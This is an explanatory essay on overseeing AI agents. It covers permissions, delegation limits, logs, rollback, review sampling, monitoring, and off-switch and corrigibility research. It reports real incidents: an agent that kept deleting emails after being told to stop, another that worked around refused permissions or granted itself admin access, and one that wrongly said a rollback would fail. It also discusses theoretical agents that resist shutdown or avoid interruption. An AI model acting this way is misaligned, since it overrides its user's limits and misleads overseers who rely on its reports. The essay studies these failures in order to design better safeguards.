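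A refusal can leave the agent's remaining authority unclear. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex and refused several of its requests. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," she said. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but she couldn't tell. Suppose she had denied it access to a customer database. If her reason was that the data was private, a copy in another folder should have been off limits too, but if the database was only busy, using the copy might have been a good solution. A rule for one command can't express that difference, so a limit on data should cover every copy of the data and every tool that could access it.

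### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison reproduces her account.

This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to give the model room to continue. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

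Yue's screenshot shows messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She asked what was going on, told the agent not to do that, and then told it twice to stop, the second time in capital letters. The agent kept running commands. Yue couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

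Her instruction was text that the model had to retain and follow, whereas an enforced limit works outside the model. If the harness had required approval for any command that deletes email, the agent would have had to wait even after losing the instruction. If the email service had given the agent a read-only credential, the agent couldn't have deleted anything, whichever command it tried. The credential is safer because an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to delete email in ways that the approval rule doesn't recognise.

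The problem couldn't have appeared in the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction. A simple way to test an enforced limit is to tell the agent to delete one worthless email and check that the deletion fails. This doesn't prove the limit has no gaps, but the result doesn't depend on how much of the conversation remains in the model's context.

Enforced limits can also block actions the owner has approved. With read-only access, the agent couldn't have deleted the emails even after Yue approved its suggestions, so she would have had to delete them herself or grant temporary access for that list. Instructions are still necessary for limits a program can't easily check, such as not promising a customer anything unusual. They are best kept for cases where the owner could accept the result if the agent ignored them.

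### How people loosen their limits

Most of the 107 software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions said they would never give an agent certain kinds of access: 61.7% ruled out sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out administrator privileges. About half said they set constraints before the agent starts. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access when it had clear bounds.

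In practice, people use looser settings. By June 2026, about half (49.5%) of Claude Code's active command-line users had written shell rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, about 48% of active users had given the agent nearly unlimited authority over the command line, and in the second about 24%. Either way, they are a large share of the people who wrote rules.

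Anthropic's users and the surveyed practitioners are different groups, so the figures don't prove that people break their own rules. But a developer could easily break their own rules without realising it, because a Python script can read any file the user's account can read. Someone who never intends to share sensitive data may share it by allowing the agent to run Python for tests.

The software makes it easy for users to loosen an agent's limits. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Choosing "don't ask again" turns one approval, perhaps given in a hurry, into lasting authority. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user wants in future.

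Temporary permissions would help. Tomašev and colleagues propose lasting permissions for routine, reversible work and, for high-stakes tasks, permissions that expire when the task ends. If the firm's owner approves a payment to a new supplier, the harness could allow one payment to that account instead of adding it permanently. She would have to approve the next payment too, but the agent couldn't use an old exception to make a payment she had never considered.

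In one experiment with 113 people, rules written by users blocked less overreach than approving each action did, so asking users to write better rules isn't enough by itself.

### Permitted actions outside the task

An agent can overreach, doing something its user didn't ask for, while staying within its permissions. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions had created extra files and edited the project's documentation.

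Anthropic gives a more serious example from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer blocked the change because the role didn't match the request. A list of permitted tools that allowed the agent to assign roles wouldn't have caught this.

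Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to help identify 6,623 reports of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 7.5% of these reports, the agent did work outside the task; in 4.2%, it took consequential actions without asking; in 1.3%, it got around a security control; and in 1.2%, it asked for permission unnecessarily.

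These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents overreach. People are more likely to post about dramatic or annoying failures, and they can't post about ones they never notice. The posts also came from communities where coding is a major use. Many users may have turned prompts off, so the small number of complaints about unnecessary requests doesn't mean that most users would accept more of them.

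Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the 23 types. Users expected the types they judged more severe to be harder to notice. The severe but hard-to-notice types included getting around security controls, acting without asking, and giving too much power to other agents. The exact rankings are uncertain because only 14 to 17 people rated each type. But the pattern is a reason to enforce limits before an agent acts, since users may not find the worst violations later.

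People who had experienced failures of this kind often proposed changing the agent's permissions. Across all types of failure, however, people with first-hand experience were more likely to suggest new instructions or manual checks, while those who had only imagined the failure leaned more towards changing permissions. New instructions are quick to write, but they leave the agent with the same ability to exceed its authority.

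Granting narrower access for each task is safer. The developer with several projects could give the agent write access to one of them and read access to the rest. The harness would then block changes to the other projects without interpreting her request, but it could not detect whether an edit inside the permitted project was necessary. A reviewer, human or automated, must judge that by comparing the edit with what she asked for.

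### When an agent delegates to another agent

An agent may delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents. The firm's agent could use one to extract amounts from invoices and another to draft emails. If both receive all the main agent's permissions, an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the first to make a payment, even though it doesn't need access to money to read invoices.

To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose *privilege attenuation*, which means an agent may pass on only the part of its authority that the smaller task requires. The invoice reader would get read-only access to the invoice folder, and the email writer would be able to save drafts but not send them. They also suggest requiring separate permission to delegate, because an agent that can do a job well may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. If the system detects suspicious behaviour,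 it should cancel the permissions all along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues don't test these design proposals in an experiment.

Attenuation doesn't automatically limit the total that sub-agents can spend. If the firm's agent may spend €10,000 a month and authorises three sub-agents to spend €4,000 each, none exceeds the original limit, but together they can spend €12,000. The harness has to divide the budget among them or check every payment against one shared balance. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

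The meaning of a task can also shift as it passes from one agent to another. The owner asks for "a quick answer to the supplier", her agent tells a sub-agent to "resolve the supplier's request", and the sub-agent accepts the twelve-month contract. Each step looks like a reasonable reading of the one before. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out any instruction that doesn't violate a firm rule, and so pass such errors along. If the sub-agent received the owner's original words along with the rewritten task, it or a reviewer could notice the difference.

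When a sub-agent reaches its limit, it can ask the agent above it for approval. That agent may approve the request only if it has the authority itself. Otherwise, the request has to go to the owner. For example, neither the sub-agent that writes emails nor the firm's agent has the authority to accept a contract, so the owner has to decide.

Nobody can expect the owner to inspect every sub-agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An AI agent has no money of its own to compensate anyone, so its acceptance of liability would be meaningful only if a company agreed to pay. If no company will, the agent should stop and ask the human.

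## What can a human still do after the agent has acted?

Some mistakes get past approval rules and authority limits. When the small firm's owner opens her log on Friday, she may be able to undo some of Monday's actions, for example by restoring the deleted folder. She can limit further damage by blocking payments to the fraudster's account, and change the agent's permissions so it can't make the same mistake again. She can also establish who was responsible, which matters if the bank or an insurer disputes the loss. These last three steps are worth taking even if she can't recover the €4,800.

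Later review also has an advantage over prior approval, because a result is often easier to judge than a proposal. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, compare judging the result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that for an audit report, checking the process may be better. Their argument also depends on being able to undo a bad result or limit beforehand the damage it can do.

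### What the log has to record

A log that only lists the agent's actions is enough to discover a mistake, but not to deal with it. Each use of the log needs different information:

| Use | What the log must record | Example from Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the action | The earlier state, the exact change, and any reference number from an outside service | Where the backup of the folder is, and the bank's payment reference |
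| Limiting further damage | What the action relied on, and which later actions relied on it | Every payment that used the account number from the fraudster's email |
| Correcting permissions | The rule that let the action through | The supplier's name matched the list, and no rule checked the account |
| Establishing responsibility | Who set the task and the limits, who approved the action, and what they saw | The owner set the minimum age for deleting records at five years |

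*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. These links are easy to leave out, but if a record turns out to be false, they let the owner find every action that relied on it without rereading the whole log. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

The harness should write the log, because the agent's account may be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture that uses this case, recommends a receipt for every effect. Before execution, the receipt records the intended action, the current state and a plan for undoing the action. At execution, it adds the approver's identity and the credentials the agent used. Afterwards, it adds the effects that the software observed. For a payment, that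 means checking the bank's records instead of accepting the agent's statement that it paid.

### Rollback and compensation

*Rollback* restores an earlier state, as when the owner recovers a folder from a backup. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets the agent's action, such as a refund. After a refund, the charge and the refund both remain on the bank statement, and the customer may have gone without the money for a week.

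Compensation comes from research on databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that the system makes either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the system usually locks the records involved, so a transaction that takes hours can hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. They called the series a saga. Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

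*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use an airline example to show why the system can't simply restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the agent adds one, and two other customers then book. Setting the number back to 40 would erase their bookings, while subtracting one from the current 43 gives the correct total of 42.

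Other people may also have acted on the mistake. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods after the shop has already ordered replacements and added her to its mailing list. Undoing everything that followed from the sale could mean undoing a great many other transactions. Compensation leaves those in place and returns the records to a consistent state, though not necessarily the one they would be in if the sale had never happened. Someone still has to decide, as a matter of business policy, whether to cancel the replacement order.

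### Undo for AI agents

Patil and colleagues built these ideas into GoEX, a runtime (software that executes an agent's actions). For databases, it offers two kinds of undo. With *reversal*, a language model writes a command that should cancel the original one, and GoEX can first test the pair on a small mock database. Other people can keep working in the meantime, but the undo command may be wrong. With *versioning*, which is a form of staging, the database keeps the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. This makes undo reliable but slows the database down.

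GoEX also records whether each undo command worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. Tolerating one error is reasonable for a Slack message but not for the only copy of a file. When an action can't be undone, GoEX relies on narrow permissions, such as letting an agent read email but not send it.

Later systems keep better records of how an agent's steps depend on each other. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so that it can compensate for a step long after the agent took it. *Atomix* (2026) compensates for reversible effects where it can and holds back irreversible ones until the whole transaction is settled. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) can also roll back local changes, and it holds messages and other outside effects until it has checked the whole task. Rollback took a median of about four milliseconds in the paper's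 tests. But once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record it and help with compensation.

Compensating across outside services is much less reliable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, compensates for the earlier calls in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this correctly in two of three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. An ordinary agent failed every time with both models, even with instructions on how to recover. Three runs are too few to conclude that the stronger model is worse at this, but cancelling two bookings is a simple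 job and none of the systems did it dependably.

Perera and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that an action had no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating tool for it. This is risky because a permanent deletion can't be reversed and so has no compensating tool. RAC could finish its rollback with the data still missing.

A compensating action can also do harm. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action has its own permissions, dependencies and failures. Designers disagree about whether it needs separate permission. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that authorises an action also authorises its compensation if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation. Automatic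 permission makes sense for cancelling a free reservation within minutes. If cancelling would forfeit a €900 fare, the agent should ask the owner, who may prefer to keep the ticket and change the date.

### Why delay makes mistakes worse

RAC usually starts when a tool reports an error. Monday's fraudulent payment produced no error, because the bank correctly carried out the agent's request. Someone has to notice such a mistake before anyone can undo it, and the loss usually grows in the meantime.

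When an agent repeats a mistake, the loss grows until someone notices. If it misreads a price list and overpays by €20 on five invoices a day, the firm loses €100 in a day, €700 in a week and about €3,000 in a month. The loss grows faster if people or agents build on the mistake, which Patil and colleagues list among the problems of delayed feedback. If each wrong record led to one more every day, a single wrong record would become 16 after four days and 1,024 after ten. Delay also removes ways to fix the mistake, since backups expire and a fraudster can move the money.

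If a mistake does *h* of harm a day and is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, reviewing every *T* days limits the average harm to *h·T*/2, provided the next review catches it. If each review has a probability *r* of catching the mistake, it goes undetected for an average of *T*(1/*r* − 1/2) days. With weekly reviews, that is three and a half days if every review catches the mistake, and ten and a half if each has a 50% chance of catching it.

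The owner can use the same reasoning to decide how often to read the log. Suppose a review costs *C* and mistakes of this kind begin at a rate of *m* per day. If every review works, reviews and losses together cost *C*/*T* + *m·h·T*/2 per day, which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*C*/(*m·h*))

If a review costs €30 and a new mistake begins every 100 days and costs €100 a day, she should read the log about every eight days. At €1,000 a day, she should read it every two and a half days. The formula doesn't help with the €4,800 payment, because nearly all of that loss happened at once.

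### How much of the log should she read?

An owner whose agent takes twelve actions a week can read them all, but a company whose agents take 10,000 a week can't, so its reviewers might read a random sample.

If a share *p* of actions is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen actions include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that probability must be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

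| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions to review | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs to review 598 actions instead of 299 when 1% are wrong.

A sample large enough to reveal one error can still miss most of the others. If 100 of the week's 10,000 actions are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them and miss the other 97. That may be enough if the errors share a cause. One overpaid invoice, for example, can lead the reviewer to a price list the agent misread, and from there to the other overpayments. But a sample of this size has about a 97% chance of missing a single fraudulent payment.

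Random review is good for estimating how often an agent goes wrong and for finding common mistakes, including unexpected ones. Finding no errors in a random sample of 299 actions is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rare, serious error such as deleting a database.

When harm is rare and serious, reviewers do better by starting with the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful. A random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. If a risk score places half of the harmful actions among its top 300, a reviewer who reads those 300 will see five. Even a weaker ranking beats random choice as long as its top 3% of actions contain more than 3% of the harmful ones.

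Even a crude ranking can help. If the owner picked one of Monday's five payments at random, she would have a 20% chance of choosing the fraudulent one. Making each payment's chance proportional to its amount would raise that to 84%. The contract email and the deletion have no amounts, so she would need another way to rank them.

If a ranking gives harmful actions low scores, a reviewer who reads only the top of the list will never find out. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a similar blind spot for most edits inside the project folder. A company can guard against this by reserving part of its review time for randomly chosen actions that were ranked low-risk. If reviewers check fifty of these in a week and find no errors, the error rate among such actions is probably below 6%. After six weeks without errors, it is probably below about 1%.

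### Watching the agent while it works

Live monitoring falls between approval and later review. The agent acts without waiting for permission, while a person watches and can interrupt it before it does more. Unlike a veto, an interruption usually comes too late to stop the action that prompted it.

Monitoring works best against harm that takes many steps. If an agent is deleting 1,000 emails at ten a second, a user who stops it after 20 seconds saves 800 of them. Monitoring couldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because a single call deleted it. The user also needs a stop control that works, which Yue lacked, so she had to run to her computer. Even a timely interruption can leave a job half done, with files moved but the links to them not yet updated, so the user may still need to roll back the changes.

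*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on how people use this kind of control. Anthropic analysed sessions in Claude Code and, separately, 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

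On the public API, Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Of all calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% looked irreversible.

That last figure is about 8,000 calls. Even a small share of calls can affect many tasks, because an agent can make many calls in one task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, where their share would be much higher.

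Anthropic lists several limits. The data cover one company's models, and Claude classified the records, which no human could inspect. When staff checked Claude's work on other data, it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower than 87% and 67%. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, count for more in the sample.

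### Are experienced users still supervising?

Automatic approvals and interruptions both rise as users gain experience, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

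The increase counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop watching, because they couldn't interrupt very often if they did. But it has other possible explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and Claude Code's settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. Longer turns would also leave more time to interrupt. And the approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

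Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the reasons are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct Claude or add context rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

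A low rate of intervention doesn't prove that people are neglecting oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, because they paid less attention, or both. The number of interventions doesn't show which, and the study didn't measure the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time.

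Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) gives reason to doubt how independently experts judge an agent's work. In the experiment, 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, whereas with two options and no influence from the agent, they would have chosen it about half the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But an analyst who adopts the agent's view that easily may not notice when it is wrong, however closely she watches.

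The February data suggest only that many experienced users are present for at least part of the agent's work and sometimes redirect it. To learn whether they would prevent harm, researchers could plant harmful-looking actions in sessions that run without approval and count how many users interrupt in time. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did something similar for approval prompts, but the testers didn't have to spot a dangerous command while the agent kept working.

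## Which checks depend on the agent's cooperation?

Human control is weaker if the agent misreports what it can undo or keeps going after someone tells it to stop. In the incidents above, Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. Neither agent necessarily meant harm, but Lemkin was relying on an accurate answer and Yue on the agent following her instruction.

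Some checks work whatever the agent does, because software outside the agent enforces them. Others depend on the agent to describe an action accurately, report its doubts or accept a refusal. How far people can rely on this cooperation depends partly on whether deferring to a human serves the agent's own objective.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known model of this problem. An agent is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It tries to get the best result for her without knowing *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

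If she judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The expected value of deferring is therefore E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting, E[*U*], or of stopping, 0. If the agent believes that *U* could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

Suppose the small firm's agent is considering a supplier's offer. The offer has an 80% chance of suiting the owner, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance of committing her to something she doesn't want, which is worth −30.

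| Choice | If the offer is good (80%) | If the offer is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a fallible reviewer | +9.7 | −25.9 | 2.6 |
| Defer to her when asking costs 1 | +8.7 | −26.9 | 1.6 |

The fallible reviewer approves 97% of good offers and stops 13.6% of bad ones. These rates are illustrative and come from Claude Code's overall approval figures and Anthropic's experiment with testers. Asking this reviewer is barely better than acting without asking, and it is worse if asking reduces the payoff by 1. The agent then has a reason to bypass her even though its goal is to do what is best for her. With that reduction, asking is worthwhile only if she stops more than about 21% of bad offers. Careless review therefore lets harmful actions through and also weakens the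 agent's incentive to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error too. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

*σ*²·E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|·Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, *π*′ is its slope, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the agent is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones, and less attractive when the agent has a strong opinion that she often overrules. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

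The model of human error is optimistic. In it, mistakes are most common when little is at stake, and even the most error-prone human refuses a harmful action more than half the time. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

Repeating the game creates another difficulty. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. An agent that maximizes total value will stay on, because it can propose the other action in the next round. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this because the human can then reject one action without shutting the agent down. An order to shut down then means that she wants nothing further from the agent.

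### Agents that are wrongly certain

An agent defers because it thinks it might be wrong, so an overconfident agent has little reason to defer. Suppose the agent in the example is 99% sure that the offer is good, when the true probability is 80%. The owner is a perfect judge, and asking her lowers the payoff by 1. The agent expects her judgment to prevent an average loss of only 0.3 (1% of 30), so it accepts the offer without asking. At the true probability, accepting without asking is worth 2 on average, compared with 7 for asking.

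Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident agent is ineffective, and that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also note that the human is the agent's only source of information in their game. If the agent had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a further condition on the result, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

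An agent can also be wrong about what people want in a way that no feedback corrects. If it is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat her request for chocolate as a mistake about her own tastes.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game with a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. In half of those cases, the agent ignores every instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50. That subtracts 2.5 from the game's expected value, more than the human can gain even when everything goes well.

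Carey then made the agent obey shutdown instructions automatically, whatever its reward function recommended. The human could now expect a gain of 0.9. But the losses returned when the agent had a way to avoid the state in which the button worked. This is a good argument for enforcing limits outside the agent, because a small piece of software that halts the agent is much easier to verify than the agent's whole model of human preferences. But that software has to cover every route the agent could take.

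*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result assumes the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility, when getting an agent to do this is itself an unsolved problem. If the agent has some other goal, the human's refusal gives it no evidence about whether the action serves that goal.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

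Even a well-meaning agent and a perfectly rational human may do better if the agent sometimes acts alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

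| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks but can't tell the human which code it has, her best rule is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The old code can do little damage on the wrong system, so the agent does better by running it without asking than by risking a refusal.

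If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and the average payoff would be 2. An accurate description would therefore make asking every time the best policy. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more, but still incomplete, information, or allowing limited communication, can sometimes mean that the agent defers less under the best policy.

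The agent may also need to know what the human has seen, or it may not understand why she wants it to stop. *Human Control* (2023) includes this knowledge among four conditions that together ensure that a preference-learning agent shuts down when it should.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it. The agent must let its makers change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, and preserve its makers' ability to correct it even as it creates new systems.

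"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly. The paper therefore examines a method that makes shutting down and continuing to run equally valuable to the agent, so that it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

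Making an agent indifferent to whether a button is pressed has side effects. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected reward from watching the coin is 5. Under the tested formula, the agent can raise its expected reward to 10 by building a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, because it evaluates its actions as if nobody will press the button. It also would not give up even a small amount of reward to make sure that new software it writes obeys the button.

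A coding agent may start a background job that keeps running after the user stops the agent. A harness can solve this without changing the agent's goals if it tracks every process the agent starts and ends them all together.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards. This is a reason not to expect a well-chosen reward to produce full cooperation, though it doesn't rule out full cooperation from agents built in other ways.

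### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience may also learn to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing and carrying boxes averages 0.5. The robot may learn to stay inside, although carrying boxes is the more important job and the person intervened only to keep it dry.

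An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns. It should behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a common learning algorithm, Q-learning, can have this property. It values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it needs a simple modification. With either algorithm, the agent still needs enough uninterrupted attempts to explore.

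Their proof assumes the designer has specified the right reward, so it doesn't help when the goal itself is wrong. But the bias they describe could also affect agents that ask for approval. A coding agent trained on sessions in which every refused request lowered its score might learn to word requests more persuasively or to choose actions that need no approval.

### Training an agent to ask

Today's agents don't usually calculate an expected value before each tool call, so whether they defer depends largely on their training. *The Veto Variable* discusses AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could plausibly make corrigibility stable.

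In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) tried to train agents to ask at the right moments. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can change an action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. It reached its goal without entering the lava, even though the simulated human only picked safe moves at random. Training also reduced safety violations in a test with office and household tools, where a second language model played the human.

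These results are encouraging, but unlike a human, a language model that learns alongside the agent doesn't get tired or have other work to do. Overman and Bayati also deliberately gave the human no way to override an agent that didn't ask. An agent that asks is deferring voluntarily, so the harness can't treat an action as safe just because the agent hasn't asked about it.

Asking the human more often isn't always better. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an agent that asks even when its proposal is good adds to the burden of oversight, and the human may stop the proposal.

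### What each control point needs from the agent

Each control point needs something different from the agent, and outside software can often supply it instead:

| Control point | What it may need from the agent | What outside software can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | An honest description | Show the exact call and its effects |
| Approval above a threshold | Honest confidence | Read the amount from the call or estimate the risk separately |
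| Approval of irreversible actions | Correct labels | Look up the tool and check whether a backup exists |
| Decisions outside authority limits | Acceptance of a refusal | Withhold the credential or block the call |
| Review after execution | A complete log | Record every call where the agent can't edit the record |

Claude Code's automated reviewer can check actions without the agent's account of its work. It judges what a command does, however the agent has packaged it, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught more overreach when the agent's own messages and the results from its tools were withheld. Withholding the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

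The same problem arises when one agent delegates to another. The main agent's instruction looks like the user's to the sub-agent, so every task seems authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, but at that stage it only adds a warning.

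A confidence threshold depends on the agent to report its confidence accurately. Nobody outside the agent can directly verify that it is 95% sure, and comparing its past statements with outcomes may not reveal errors that occur only in unusual cases. A money threshold doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, provided it applies to a running total so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting a large payment.

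If an agent decides which of its actions are irreversible, it can skip approval by labelling an irreversible action as reversible. Software outside the agent can look up some of the relevant facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code gives its reviewer the project's current state to show what would be lost. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, since a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public.

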